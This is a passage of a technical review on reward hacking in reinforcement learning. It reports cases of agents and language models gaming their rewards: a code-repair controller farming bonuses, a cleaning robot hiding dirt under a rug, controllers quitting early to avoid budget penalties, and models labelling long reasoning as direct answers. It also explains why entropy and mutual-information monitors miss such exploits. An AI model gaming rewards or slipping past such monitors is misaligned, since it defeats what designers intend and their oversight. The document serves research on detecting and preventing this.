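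Whether a policy counts as gaming also depends on what the designer wants. If the grader added 0.05 per check instead of subtracting it, the constant policy would earn 1.20 and the adaptive policy 1.10, with every answer correct in both cases. A designer who cares only about correctness would lose nothing, and there would be no reversal under the strict definition, but a designer who has to pay for the checks would be worse off. Under the broader definition used here, gaming includes raising the proxy while the true reward stays level, so the extra checks count as gaming for both designers.

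Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. The first condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and the second excludes results that are mediocre but no worse than the base policy's. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave much as human drivers do. Optimising it breaks the correlation, and commutes become longer than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control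 and blood-glucose regulation, and in training a language model on a learned model of human preferences.

With the shuffled policy as the base, this definition classifies all the other policies as expected. Both exploits fall below 0.65, and both honest policies exceed it. A weaker base lowers the threshold, so the definition can miss real cheating. For example, a policy that makes one check on every question has a true reward of 0.45, and the cheap exploit exceeds that with 0.475. The cheap exploit answers no more questions correctly than that policy does, but it saves a check on each hard one.

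### State dependence and intent are separate questions

Whether a policy responds to the state and whether it earns its reward as intended are independent properties, so they form a two-by-two table.

| | Earns its reward as intended | Earns its reward through a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| **State-conditioned** | Adaptive | Cheap exploit, costly exploit |
| **Not state-conditioned** | Constant, shuffled | None of the five |

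The columns separate policies by how they earn their reward, regardless of how much they earn, so the shuffled policy belongs on the left. A policy that used three checks on every question to rewrite the grader's record would fill the empty cell. It would earn a proxy reward of 0.85, the same as three honest checks on every question, without producing any correct answers. The loop in the Boat Race environment nearly fits this cell, because once the agent has reached the tile, stepping on and off it needs only a two-step schedule.

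Measures of state dependence show only which row a policy belongs in. Treating every policy in the lower row as suspect would wrongly flag the constant policy and the walking robots that follow sine waves, and it would miss both exploits.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes loopholes in the reward from gaps in the environment, such as a bug that lets an agent bypass the task. Fixing a loophole requires a different reward, while fixing a gap requires repairing the environment or constraining it more tightly. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. A budget involves both, since the charge for each step or token is part of the reward and the cap is part of the environment, and a policy can exploit either.

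### A code-repair controller that rarely stopped

In a 2026 student project at Stanford University, a neural network of about 7,000 parameters controlled a language model that repaired faulty Python programs. Training did not change the language model. At each step the controller received 30 numbers describing progress and chose one of eight actions, such as editing the code, writing a new test, running the tests or stopping. An episode ended when the controller chose to stop or after 20 steps.

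The students compared three rewards. The sparse reward gave 1 for stopping with all visible tests passing. The cost-aware reward also subtracted a small amount for the tokens and test runs used. The shaped reward added eight terms to the sparse one to encourage careful checking. These included 0.05 for each new valid test, 0.10 if a new test exposed a bug, and 0.02 for running the tests after an edit. The students trained each version with five random seeds and evaluated it on 29 held-out problems.

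| Controller or baseline | Held-out pass rate | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 0.000 | 9.04 |
| Sparse reward | 0.736 | 4.84 |
| Cost-aware reward | 0.782 | 3.42 |
| Random actions | 0.483 | 3.17 |
| One call to the model, no controller | 0.793 | 1.00 |

All five seeds trained on the shaped reward ended at zero. The shaped controller ran tests more often than the cost-aware one (31% of actions against 8%), stopped less often (4% against 19%), and averaged 14.5 steps per episode instead of 5.2. Stopping ends the bonuses, and ten new tests that each expose a bug would earn 1.50 before deductions, more than the 1 for finishing. The controller gamed both the reward and the budget, because it collected bonuses with steps that the repair didn't need.

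Four of the five seeds learned the task before collapsing. About nine updates into training they passed 80% to 90% of a ten-problem sample, and by update 29 they passed none. This happened even though the students had already closed one loophole by giving the test-running bonus only for the first run after each edit. The result comes from one set of bonuses in one small environment, so it doesn't show that detailed rewards generally fail. The behaviour also wasn't the best way to exploit the reward. The controller's input included the step number, so it could have collected bonuses for 19 steps and then stopped with a working program to earn the final reward of 1 too.

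The sparse-reward controller's entropy was 94.7% of the value for eight equally likely actions, and training had barely changed it, so the policy appears to have learned almost nothing. If the students averaged entropy over states, as is usual, the mutual information between state and action was at most 0.11 of a possible 2.08 nats. Yet the controller passed 73.6% of problems, against 48.3% for random actions. The likely explanation is that training runs sampled actions at random, while the evaluation was deterministic. If the controller always took its most probable action in the evaluation, a slight preference that hardly affects the entropy would decide every move. Deterministic evaluation may also have made the shaped controller's collapse look more complete, since it would turn a tendency to run tests into a fixed habit.

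In the last row of the table, a single call to the language model did as well as the best controller, within the uncertainty, with less than a third of the calls. The cost-aware controller wasn't cheating, but it made no measurable improvement over the model alone. Without that baseline, a tester might have credited the controller with the model's success.

### A gridworld where the gap can be counted

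*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an environment in which cheating can be measured exactly. A robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can cover dirt with a rug, or pick it up and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time. The proxy reward is based on a sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, so it rises whether the robot covers dirt or picks it up. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

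Osei defines a cost of 1 for each patch of dirt the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Over any episode,

proxy = true + cost,

where "proxy" means the total increase in the sensor's count. A covered patch adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. A delivered unit adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. A unit that the robot picks up but never delivers adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost, and untouched dirt adds nothing to anything. A designer who capped the cost at K would know that the true reward was at least the proxy minus K in every episode, although Osei didn't train an agent under such a cap.

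The sensor count barely distinguishes a policy that covers dirt from an honest one. On 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covers dirt reached a final sensor count of 24.0 with no deliveries, and a hand-written honest policy reached 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries on average. Osei then trained one agent on the proxy alone and another with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost. Both finished with a reported sensor count of 23, but the first agent covered two patches and delivered nothing, while the second covered none and delivered two units. Osei reports that the identity held for both agents (2 = 0 + 2 and 3 = 2 + 1).

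These figures are not fully consistent. The sensor count starts at 20, so a final count of 23 is an increase of 3, which matches the second agent but not the first. Osei also says the second agent shows no abandonment, but it covered nothing and still had a cost of 1, which can only come from dirt it was carrying at the end.

That leftover cost may arise because an agent could gain by picking up a unit of dirt early and never delivering it. The penalty for undelivered dirt comes on the last step, and training discounts each later step by 5%, so a penalty of 2 that is 14 or more steps away weighs less than the 1 gained by picking up the dirt. The agent also can't tell when the penalty is due, because its input doesn't include the time.

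We can't credit the second agent's improvement to the penalty alone either, because Osei also trained it for 800 episodes instead of 500 and took half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The identity is sound, but it requires the designer to know every way to cheat in advance and be able to count each one. It also doesn't show which row of the two-by-two table each agent belongs in. Both agents trained and finished on a single fixed layout, where a memorised sequence of moves could do as well as reading the grid.

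### Quitting early to avoid a penalty

A penalty for exceeding a budget can reward bad behaviour. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, trained a controller to guide a separate language model through mathematics problems. At each step the controller receives the reasoning so far and the percentage of the token budget remaining, then chooses the model's next action, such as planning, checking or concluding. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus a penalty for exceeding the budget, the controller can avoid the penalty by concluding before the problem is solved.

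Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is half of the overspent fraction. After using 20% of its budget, the controller has no solution. If it continues, it expects to spend 140% of the budget in total and has a probability p of finding one. Giving up earns 0 and continuing earns p − 0.2 on average, so quitting earns more whenever p is below 0.2, even though it guarantees a wrong answer.

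Xia and colleagues repaired the reward by penalising unused budget when the answer is wrong. If b is the fraction of the budget remaining at the end, negative when the controller overspends, the reward is

1 + α min(b, 0) for a correct answer, and −α|b| for a wrong one,

with α set to 0.5 and no penalty within 10% of the budget. In the same example, quitting now earns −0.4, while continuing still earns p − 0.2, so the controller has no reason to give up. A correct answer that comes in under budget keeps its full reward of 1.

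They tested the repair on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, by removing the penalty for unused budget. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Controller | Budget of 9,997 tokens | Budget of 12,497 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.7% (8,693) | 59.3% (10,174) |
| Trained without the unused-budget penalty | 46.7% (5,550) | 42.0% (5,814) |
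| Trained with the repaired reward | 60.0% (8,200) | 58.0% (10,012) |

Without the extra term, spending levelled off at about 5,500 tokens however much was available. At large budgets, accuracy fell well below that of the controller before reinforcement learning, when it had only been trained to imitate example reasoning. If accuracy within the budget is the true reward, this meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the earlier controller as the base policy. At the tightest budget, 2,499 tokens, leaving out the term did no harm, since accuracy was 31.3% without it and 29.3% with it. The AIME has only 30 problems a year and each figure averages five runs, so small differences mean little, but the drop at large budgets is too big to dismiss.

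The repaired reward also has a weakness, because it encourages padding on problems the model can't solve. On these, the controller does best by using up the budget exactly, which earns 0, while giving up with 80% left earns −0.4. A designer who wants the controller to recognise such problems and stop would need a different rule.

Other rewards create similar incentives. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to any response that exceeds the maximum length, which makes an overrun worse than a wrong answer. The penalty was added because about 10% of responses in early experiments were abnormally long and repetitive. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that expects either to solve the problem or to run over should guess immediately unless its chance of success exceeds one half. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common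 alternative that penalizes length only when the answer is correct, giving 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As long as the penalty stays below 1, any chance of success gives a higher expected reward than giving up. However, the paper reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance, so removing the incentive to quit doesn't solve every problem with length penalties.

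### Reasoning under a cheaper label

A model can also reason at length and still earn the reward meant for answering directly. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose between a long "thinking" mode and a direct answer. To discourage unnecessary reasoning, developers give a larger reward for correct answers in the direct mode, for example 2 instead of 1. The training code identifies the mode from the start of the response, so a response that closes its thinking section at once counts as direct, even if more reasoning follows.

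Some models learned to close the thinking section and then reason at length. Gan and colleagues tested the first-stage model of AutoThink, a training method with no safeguard against this, on the same 2024 AIME problems. Its "direct" answers averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as many as the 11,976 in its thinking answers. It used the direct label for 22.8% of responses on these problems and 58.1% on an easier competition set, so its choice of label varied with the questions even though the label no longer meant what the designer intended. This behaviour belongs with the state-dependent exploits in the two-by-two table.

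A single length limit for all direct answers works poorly, because full reasoning on an easy question can be shorter than a plain solution to a hard one. Gan and colleagues instead set a limit for each question. It is twice the average length of the solutions the model writes after its thinking section when it answers that question with thinking. A direct answer over the limit gets a reward of −2, less than a wrong answer within it. With this rule, direct answers on the AIME problems averaged 995 tokens. AdaptThink, a method with one limit for every question, averaged 4,076 in its default setting.

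Gan and colleagues also searched the direct answers for words typical of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and found them in fewer than 10% of those answers on every benchmark. A model could keep reasoning without those words, so the fall in length is stronger evidence. The model trained with the new rule used the direct mode for only 1.7% of responses on the AIME problems, compared with 29.4% on the easier set, so the average length of direct answers on AIME comes from very few responses.

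## Entropy and what it misses

Developers rarely log mutual information while a policy trains, but they routinely log one of its two terms, the conditional entropy H(A|S), which measures how random the policy's choices still are. The training code computes it from the policy's action probabilities in the current batch of states. For a language model, each action is a token, so the logged value is an average entropy per token.

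Randomness matters because a policy-gradient method learns only from its own attempts. If all 16 attempts at a question are identical, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the rewards have no effect on the update. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual worry, entropy collapse, in which training concentrates probability on solutions the model already favoured and neglects other correct ones. The model then succeeds more often on a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds can fall.

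### How developers read the curve

Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, built a tool that monitors a training run and warns of likely faults. They expect entropy to start high, fall as the agent learns, and reach its minimum when learning converges. They list these departures from that pattern:

| Entropy during training | Likely cause |
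|---|---|
| Long plateau | The code computes the policy's targets or gradients incorrectly |
| Sharp fall or unexpected rise | The agent has stopped exploring and pursues only immediate reward |
| Severe fluctuation | The learning rate is too high |

The tool checks for a rise or plateau in entropy in the first 20% of episodes and for rapid change in the last 20%. Bouchoucha and colleagues set the default thresholds by trial and error and checked them with experts. The tool's full set of checks, which include entropy, diagnosed 10 of 12 faults from programs that users had posted on Stack Overflow. All 12 were mistakes in code or settings, such as missing exploration or a wrong discount factor. None involved a policy exploiting its reward, and a run that converged smoothly on an exploit would produce the falling entropy curve that the tool treats as healthy.

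In the question-answering example, only the shuffled policy has any conditional entropy (1 bit), so a low value can't distinguish the adaptive policy from the constant one or from either exploit. The way entropy falls during training may not distinguish them either. Suppose two training runs start from the shuffled policy, and one converges to the adaptive policy while the other converges to the costly exploit. When each run's policy picks its most likely number of checks 90% of the time, both have an entropy of 0.47 bits. If they learn at the same rate, their entropy curves are identical.

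A policy can have high entropy and still work well. If the adaptive policy had two equally good search engines and chose between them at random with equal probability for every check, each choice would add 1 bit of entropy without affecting its success. In other tasks, good performance requires precise actions and therefore low entropy. Training methods that reward entropy can fail at such control problems even where methods without that reward succeed.

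### Varied reasoning that ignores the input

*RAGEN-2* studies language-model agents that write out some reasoning before each action. X stands for everything in the model's context before it reasons at a given turn, and Z for the reasoning text, excluding the action. Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

The total variety of the reasoning is the sum of I(X;Z), the part that depends on the input, and H(Z|X), the part that remains when the input stays the same. Entropy logs track only H(Z|X), so I(X;Z) can fall to zero without any change in the log. The researchers call this template collapse. For example, an agent solving a puzzle might say in a hundred different ways that it will study the board and plan carefully, with no phrasing more likely on one board than on another.

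The two quantities define four regimes:

| | Low I(X;Z) | High I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| **High H(Z\|X)** | Template collapse | Diverse reasoning |
| **Low H(Z\|X)** | Low-entropy collapse | Compressed reasoning |

*RAGEN-2* treats diverse reasoning as the goal, which would be the wrong goal for the actions in the running example. Varied wording may help a model explore, but varying the number of checks on the same question wastes checks or leads to wrong answers. If we classify the five policies by their number of checks, the shuffled policy falls under template collapse, the constant policy under low-entropy collapse, and the adaptive policy and both exploits under compressed reasoning.

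### Scoring reasoning against every prompt

Computing I(X;Z) exactly would require a sum over all possible texts. The researchers instead estimate it from a training batch of P prompts with G attempts at each. For the k-th piece of reasoning written for prompt i, they compute

L(i,k,j) = log p(Z_ik | X_j),

the log-probability that the model would give that text if prompt j had come before it. Reasoning that depends on its prompt should be most probable after that prompt.

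Here is an invented case with three prompts and one 20-token piece of reasoning for each. The entries are log-probabilities in nats, and values closer to zero mean more probable text.

| Reasoning written for | After prompt 1 | After prompt 2 | After prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −20 | −32 | −30 |
| Prompt 2 | −34 | −24 | −29 |
| Prompt 3 | −25 | −22 | −23 |

The simplest measure is retrieval accuracy, the share of texts that score highest after their own prompt. The first two texts do, but the third is more probable after prompt 2, so the accuracy is 2/3. If the reasoning ignored the prompts, the accuracy with P prompts would be about 1/P, or 1/3 here. This chance level is 1.56% with 64 prompts and 12.5% with 8, the number that the main experiments used for each update, so a tester can't compare accuracies from batches of different sizes. Accuracy also depends on how varied the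 prompts are, because it is easier to match reasoning to a question about geometry or fractions than to one of several similar boards.

A second measure subtracts the log of the text's average probability over all the prompts from its log-probability after its own prompt, and divides by the number of tokens. For the first text this is

[−20 − log((e⁻²⁰ + e⁻³² + e⁻³⁰)/3)] / 20 ≈ 0.055 nats per token.

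The other two texts give 0.055 and −0.013, and the average over all three is 0.032. The conditional entropy estimate uses only the diagonal of the table and equals (20 + 24 + 23)/60, or about 1.12 nats per token. If each text were equally probable after every prompt, the rows would be −20, −20, −20; −24, −24, −24; and −23, −23, −23. The mutual information estimate would then be zero, but the entropy estimate would still be 1.12.

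The per-token estimate is flawed because it depends on the length of the text. It can't exceed log P divided by that length, a limit of 0.055 in the example, and the limit would double if the reasoning were half as long. *RAGEN-2* reports that reasoning became shorter in all eight training runs that it examined for length, so the per-token estimate could rise even if the reasoning depended no more on the input than before. Retrieval accuracy and a version of the estimate that isn't divided by length don't have this problem.

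The method needs extra computation but no second model. Each update used 128 attempts, and scoring each attempt against 8 prompts produces 1,024 scores, only 128 of which pair an attempt with its own prompt.

### How well the measure tracks performance

Most of the experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for up to 400 updates. The main tasks were Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid), mathematics questions, and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a total). In a plotted run without the researchers' remedy, retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did, and conditional entropy stayed high. Entropy spiked as retrieval accuracy fell, although the abstract describes this failure as undetectable from entropy. A developer following Bouchoucha and colleagues' list would have noticed the unexpected rise, but not that the reasoning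 had stopped depending on the input.

The researchers then compared runs with different training settings using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The best mutual-information measure had a correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, with one ranking accounting for only about 15% of the variation in the other. The entropy correlations are so close to zero that it is safer to call entropy uninformative than to conclude, as *RAGEN-2* does, that it points in the wrong direction.

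A separate comparison on Sokoban is less favourable to mutual information. These are four of its twelve distinct settings, which differ in how the researchers chose the prompts for each update:

| Prompts used for updates | Best task success | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 0.54 | 2.76 |
| Those holding 90% of the total reward variance | 38% | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Selected by response length | 16% | 0.91 | 1.65 |
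| Those with at least 20% of the highest reward variance | 45% | 0.36 | 3.01 |

The setting with the highest retrieval accuracy had the lowest success, and the one with the lowest accuracy had the highest success. Across all twelve settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and success is about −0.16. Without those two settings it is about +0.46, so the result depends heavily on them. The researchers measured accuracy at the point where each run's success peaked, so this comparison doesn't test whether falling accuracy gives early warning.

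### Weak reward signals and the filtering remedy

*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards. The part of the update that comes from the task depends on differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt. The researchers prove that its size is at most √Var(R|X) times a factor that doesn't depend on the rewards. The training objective also contains regularisers, which apply whatever the reward. One penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, and another gives a bonus for entropy. In the running example, 16 correct attempts at an easy question, each using one check, all earn 0.95, so every advantage is zero and only the regularisers change the policy.

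The researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the two parts of the update separately. The task part grew with the variance, while the regularisers' part stayed about the same. They then trained four models on Sokoban, each using only one quarter of the prompts at every update:

| Prompts used | Task success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
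| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

This is good evidence that reward variance matters, because the researchers controlled it directly. Entropy was nearly as high in the run with the weakest dependence on the input as in the run with the strongest.

The evidence that regularisers erase the dependence is weaker. The drift penalty pulls the model towards a reference model that itself responds to prompts, so it should preserve some dependence. In results reported in an appendix, mutual information fell sharply in the baseline run but stayed stable in runs where either regulariser was used as an intervention. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that regularisation causes the collapse.

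Their remedy ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total. In one Sokoban experiment, this kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8. The table gives peak success without filtering, then with it. PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO are policy-gradient algorithms.

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Mathematics | Countdown |
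|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| 3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| 3B, Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |
| 7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |

Across nine combinations of text model and algorithm, filtering raised peak success in 26 of 36 cases and lowered it in 8. The largest gains were mostly on Sokoban. On FrozenLake, the benefit disappeared when the randomness of moves was raised to 80% or more, where differences in reward mostly reflect luck.

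Filtering doesn't protect against reward gaming and could make it worse. In the running example, reward variance is high on a hard question when some attempts use the false stamp and others answer wrongly. The filter would keep that question and discard easy questions that every attempt solves, which would concentrate the updates on the prompts where the exploit raises the reward. The researchers warn that a capable model could inflate the variance to influence the filter.

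### Reasoning that restates the prompt

A model could score well on these measures by copying the question at the start of its reasoning. The copied words would be far more probable after their own prompt than after any other, so retrieval accuracy would approach 100% even if the rest of the reasoning was boilerplate. In later turns, the context also includes the agent's own earlier reasoning, so text that continues in the same wording would be easy to match to its context. The measure with the +0.39 correlation uses reasoning sampled from all turns, so both effects could inflate it.

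An agent's reasoning can also vary with the question when its actions don't, or the reverse. The constant policy could restate each question in detail and then always run four checks, so I(X;Z) would be high even though the number of checks didn't depend on the question. The adaptive policy could write the same sentence before every question and still run the right number of checks. An agent using either exploit could discuss the question sensibly before cheating. *RAGEN-2* reports that Sokoban success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20, when updates used only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each prompt. The agent's actions may have improved while its reasoning became more generic, but *RAGEN-2* didn't measure the two separately.

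### Why entropy changes without gaming

Training changes entropy even when nothing is wrong. Petrenko and colleagues derive an approximation for how one update changes the entropy in a state s:

ΔH ∝ −E[A(s,a) · L(s,a) · π(a|s)].

Here A is the advantage of an action, and L is its log-probability minus the average log-probability in that state. The formula assumes that raising one action's probability changes the others only as needed to keep the total at 1. Rewarding an already likely action lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one raises it.

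Discovering an exploit can therefore raise entropy. Suppose that on hard questions a policy runs three honest checks 90% of the time and uses the false stamp 10% of the time. The honest attempts earn 0.85 and the stamp earns 1.00, so training makes the stamp more likely. Entropy climbs from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, when the two are equally likely, and then falls to zero as the stamp takes over. But entropy rises and falls in the same way if the policy starts out running one useless check 90% of the time and learns to run three honest checks instead. The curve shows that the policy has switched to a new behaviour, but not whether that behaviour is honest.

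Implementation details can change entropy too. PPO and related algorithms reuse each batch for several updates and use clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once it has moved too far from its old value. DAPO, one of these algorithms, sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.28 times the old probability. The larger allowance for increases lets unlikely actions that earn reward become more common, which helps preserve entropy.

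Low numerical precision has the opposite effect. Many training systems store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. The code computes the ratio by exponentiating the difference between two rounded logarithms, and exponentiation makes upward errors larger than downward ones. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 in the difference multiply the ratio by 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005. The computed ratio therefore reaches the upper clipping limit too early and the lower one too late, and entropy falls faster. Petrenko and colleagues recommend full precision for these calculations. A developer who sees entropy collapse should check the number format and the clipping limits before drawing conclusions about the policy's behaviour.

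### Does preserving entropy improve the result?

Cui and colleagues (2025) found an empirical relationship between policy entropy and validation accuracy and proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, to slow the loss of entropy. Petrenko and colleagues found that algorithms whose entropy collapsed early performed significantly worse than those that kept it steady, for example on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate apps. In their experiments, differences in entropy that appeared only in the last few steps had little effect on performance. They argue that developers should watch entropy's whole trajectory.

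They also report that cumulative entropy up to a given checkpoint correlates with test accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because cumulative entropy can only grow during training and accuracy usually grows too. Some correlation would arise even if entropy had no influence on learning. The comparison between algorithms doesn't have that problem, but the algorithms differ in more than entropy.

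Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether raising entropy early in training leads to a higher final plateau. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics three times. One run used GRPO throughout. The other two added an entropy bonus for the first 500 steps, one to the training objective and the other to the reward, then returned to GRPO for another 500. Both bonuses raised entropy while they were active, but neither led to a higher final plateau, which shows that a large early rise in entropy can leave no visible lasting gain. The experiment had only one run per setting, so it could have missed a small benefit, and it did not test a bonus maintained throughout training.

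Jia and colleagues also plotted average entropy and accuracy over 12 runs of a smaller model and found the familiar pattern, in which accuracy levels off as entropy falls. The individual algorithms had quite different entropy curves, so the average made the link look more consistent than it was. They also tested the two methods that Cui and colleagues designed to preserve entropy, both of which modify DAPO. On Qwen3-8B, both scored below DAPO (58.0% and 61.1% against 61.9%). On the smaller model, one scored slightly below it and the other slightly above.

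Jia and colleagues' reward budgeting method improved results without raising entropy. It divides a fixed total reward of 1 among the correct answers to each question. Despite its name, it doesn't limit what a policy may use in an episode. With eight attempts, of which k are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1/k − 1/8. This is 0.875 for a single correct answer and about 0.02 each for seven, so questions the model has nearly mastered have less influence on training. When added to six existing algorithms on Qwen3-8B, the method raised average scores on five benchmarks by between 3.2 and 6.7 points, and entropy was mostly lower than without it.

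These gains also come from one training run per setting. The largest are on small tests such as the AIME, where 10 points is three problems out of 30. Jia and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B scores as averages over eight attempts per problem, yet every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of problems solved, which such averages would rarely produce. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the results are still evidence against treating a fall in entropy as a sign that a run has gone wrong.

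### Low entropy and reward-hacking damage

A 2026 experiment connects entropy more directly to reward hacking. The experimenters trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed preference data at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly they held it to its original behaviour. They then trained each version further against a learned reward computed by three smaller models, while tracking true accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured damage as the gap between the learned reward and true performance. The most conservative version had the lowest entropy and the most damage, while the least conservative version had the least damage.

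The rank correlation between conservatism and damage was 1.0, but it was based on only three points, and a random ordering of three results would give the same correlation one time in six. The experiment also varied conservatism rather than entropy itself. The more conservative versions gave less diverse answers, but they also produced more disagreement among the three reward models, so lower entropy may have accompanied the cause of the damage rather than been the cause.

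Even if the link holds, it concerns a model's vulnerability before the second stage of training begins. A developer could treat low entropy at that point as a reason to measure true performance more often. The experimenters detected the damage itself using exact-answer accuracy, a measure of true performance that the policy's entropy can't replace.

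## Saturation: when a policy sits at a limit

Falling entropy shows that a policy is settling on one behaviour in each state, and that behaviour often lies at a limit. The word "saturated" covers four different conditions, each with its own measure:

- The policy uses its whole budget. The measure is the share of episodes that reach the cap.
- Its actions lie at their bounds, such as a motor's maximum torque. The measure is the share of actions within a small tolerance of a bound.
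- It chooses one mode, such as thinking before answering, for every input. The measure is the share of inputs that get the most common mode.
- Its attempts all earn the maximum reward. The measure is the share of questions on which every sampled attempt does so.

In the question-answering example, the cap is the number of checks allowed per question.

| Policy | Questions reaching a cap of 4 | Questions reaching a cap of 3 | Share with the most common number of checks (cap of 4) | Questions the grader passes (cap of 4) |
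|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled | 0% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Cheap exploit | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Costly exploit | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With a cap of 4 checks, only the constant policy looks saturated. With a cap of 3, the adaptive policy reaches the cap on half of all questions, although its behaviour is unchanged and it still answers everything correctly. The exploit never reaches either cap, but it makes zero checks, the lower limit, on every hard question.

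A cap of 2 would also give the adaptive policy a share of 50%, but the policy would then fail every hard question, because those need three checks. Testers should therefore record whether the policy finished its work at the cap or was cut off by it. Tight caps are common. *Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoThink, whose first training stage allowed about 8,000 tokens. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 17,322 tokens on 2024 AIME problems, and the training set included AIME problems from earlier years. Many honest attempts at such problems would reach the limit.

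Average episode length doesn't determine the share of episodes that reach the cap. The code-repair controller that prolonged its episodes to collect bonuses averaged 14.5 steps out of a maximum of 20, which is compatible with any share from zero to about 71%. Even the exact share describes only one cap, so finding out how spending responds to other caps requires a budget sweep.

### Actions at their bounds

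For some tasks, the best possible policy uses only extreme actions, which engineers call bang-bang control. Suppose a cart starts at rest and must stop 4 metres away as soon as possible, with acceleration limited to 1 metre per second squared in either direction. The fastest solution is to accelerate fully for two seconds and then brake fully for two more. At half the force, the trip takes about 5.7 seconds instead of 4. Every action in the fastest solution is at a limit, but the policy still depends on the state because the cart's position and speed determine when to switch.

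*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) traces the theory of bang-bang controllers to the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers showed that they are optimal for minimum-time problems. The paper uses this work to explain why reinforcement learning also produces such controllers, and it studies policies that choose only between two extreme values. If the reward penalizes effort enough, gentler actions can become optimal, so a tester needs to know what the reward penalizes before calling extreme actions a fault. Rapid switching can still be a problem on real machines, as SAC's jerky commands were for Raffin and colleagues' walking robot.

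Clipping out-of-range actions can also inflate the measure. Many policies draw each action from a normal distribution, and the environment clips values outside the permitted range. With bounds of −1 and 1, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 32% of the clipped actions lie exactly at a bound, even if the policy has learned nothing. Recording the policy's mean action as well as the clipped one reveals the inflation.

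### Why a choice between two modes collapses

The main evidence on saturation comes from reasoning models with a thinking mode and a direct mode, like those that Gan and colleagues studied. The choice between modes usually depends on the first token or two of the response, and in many training runs the model ends up using one mode for every prompt.

A small calculation shows why. Let p be the probability of thinking, controlled by a parameter θ through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If thinking earns R_T on average and answering directly earns R_N, the expected reward is pR_T + (1 − p)R_N, and its gradient is

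dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R_T − R_N).

The step is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so both extremes are fixed points. Between them, the policy moves towards the mode with the higher average reward, unless the two averages are equal.

In the running example, let thinking mean three checks and answering directly mean one. With a charge of 0.05 per check, the rewards are:

| Question | Thinking | Direct | Difference |
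|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| Hard | 0.85 | −0.05 | +0.90 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.45 | +0.40 |

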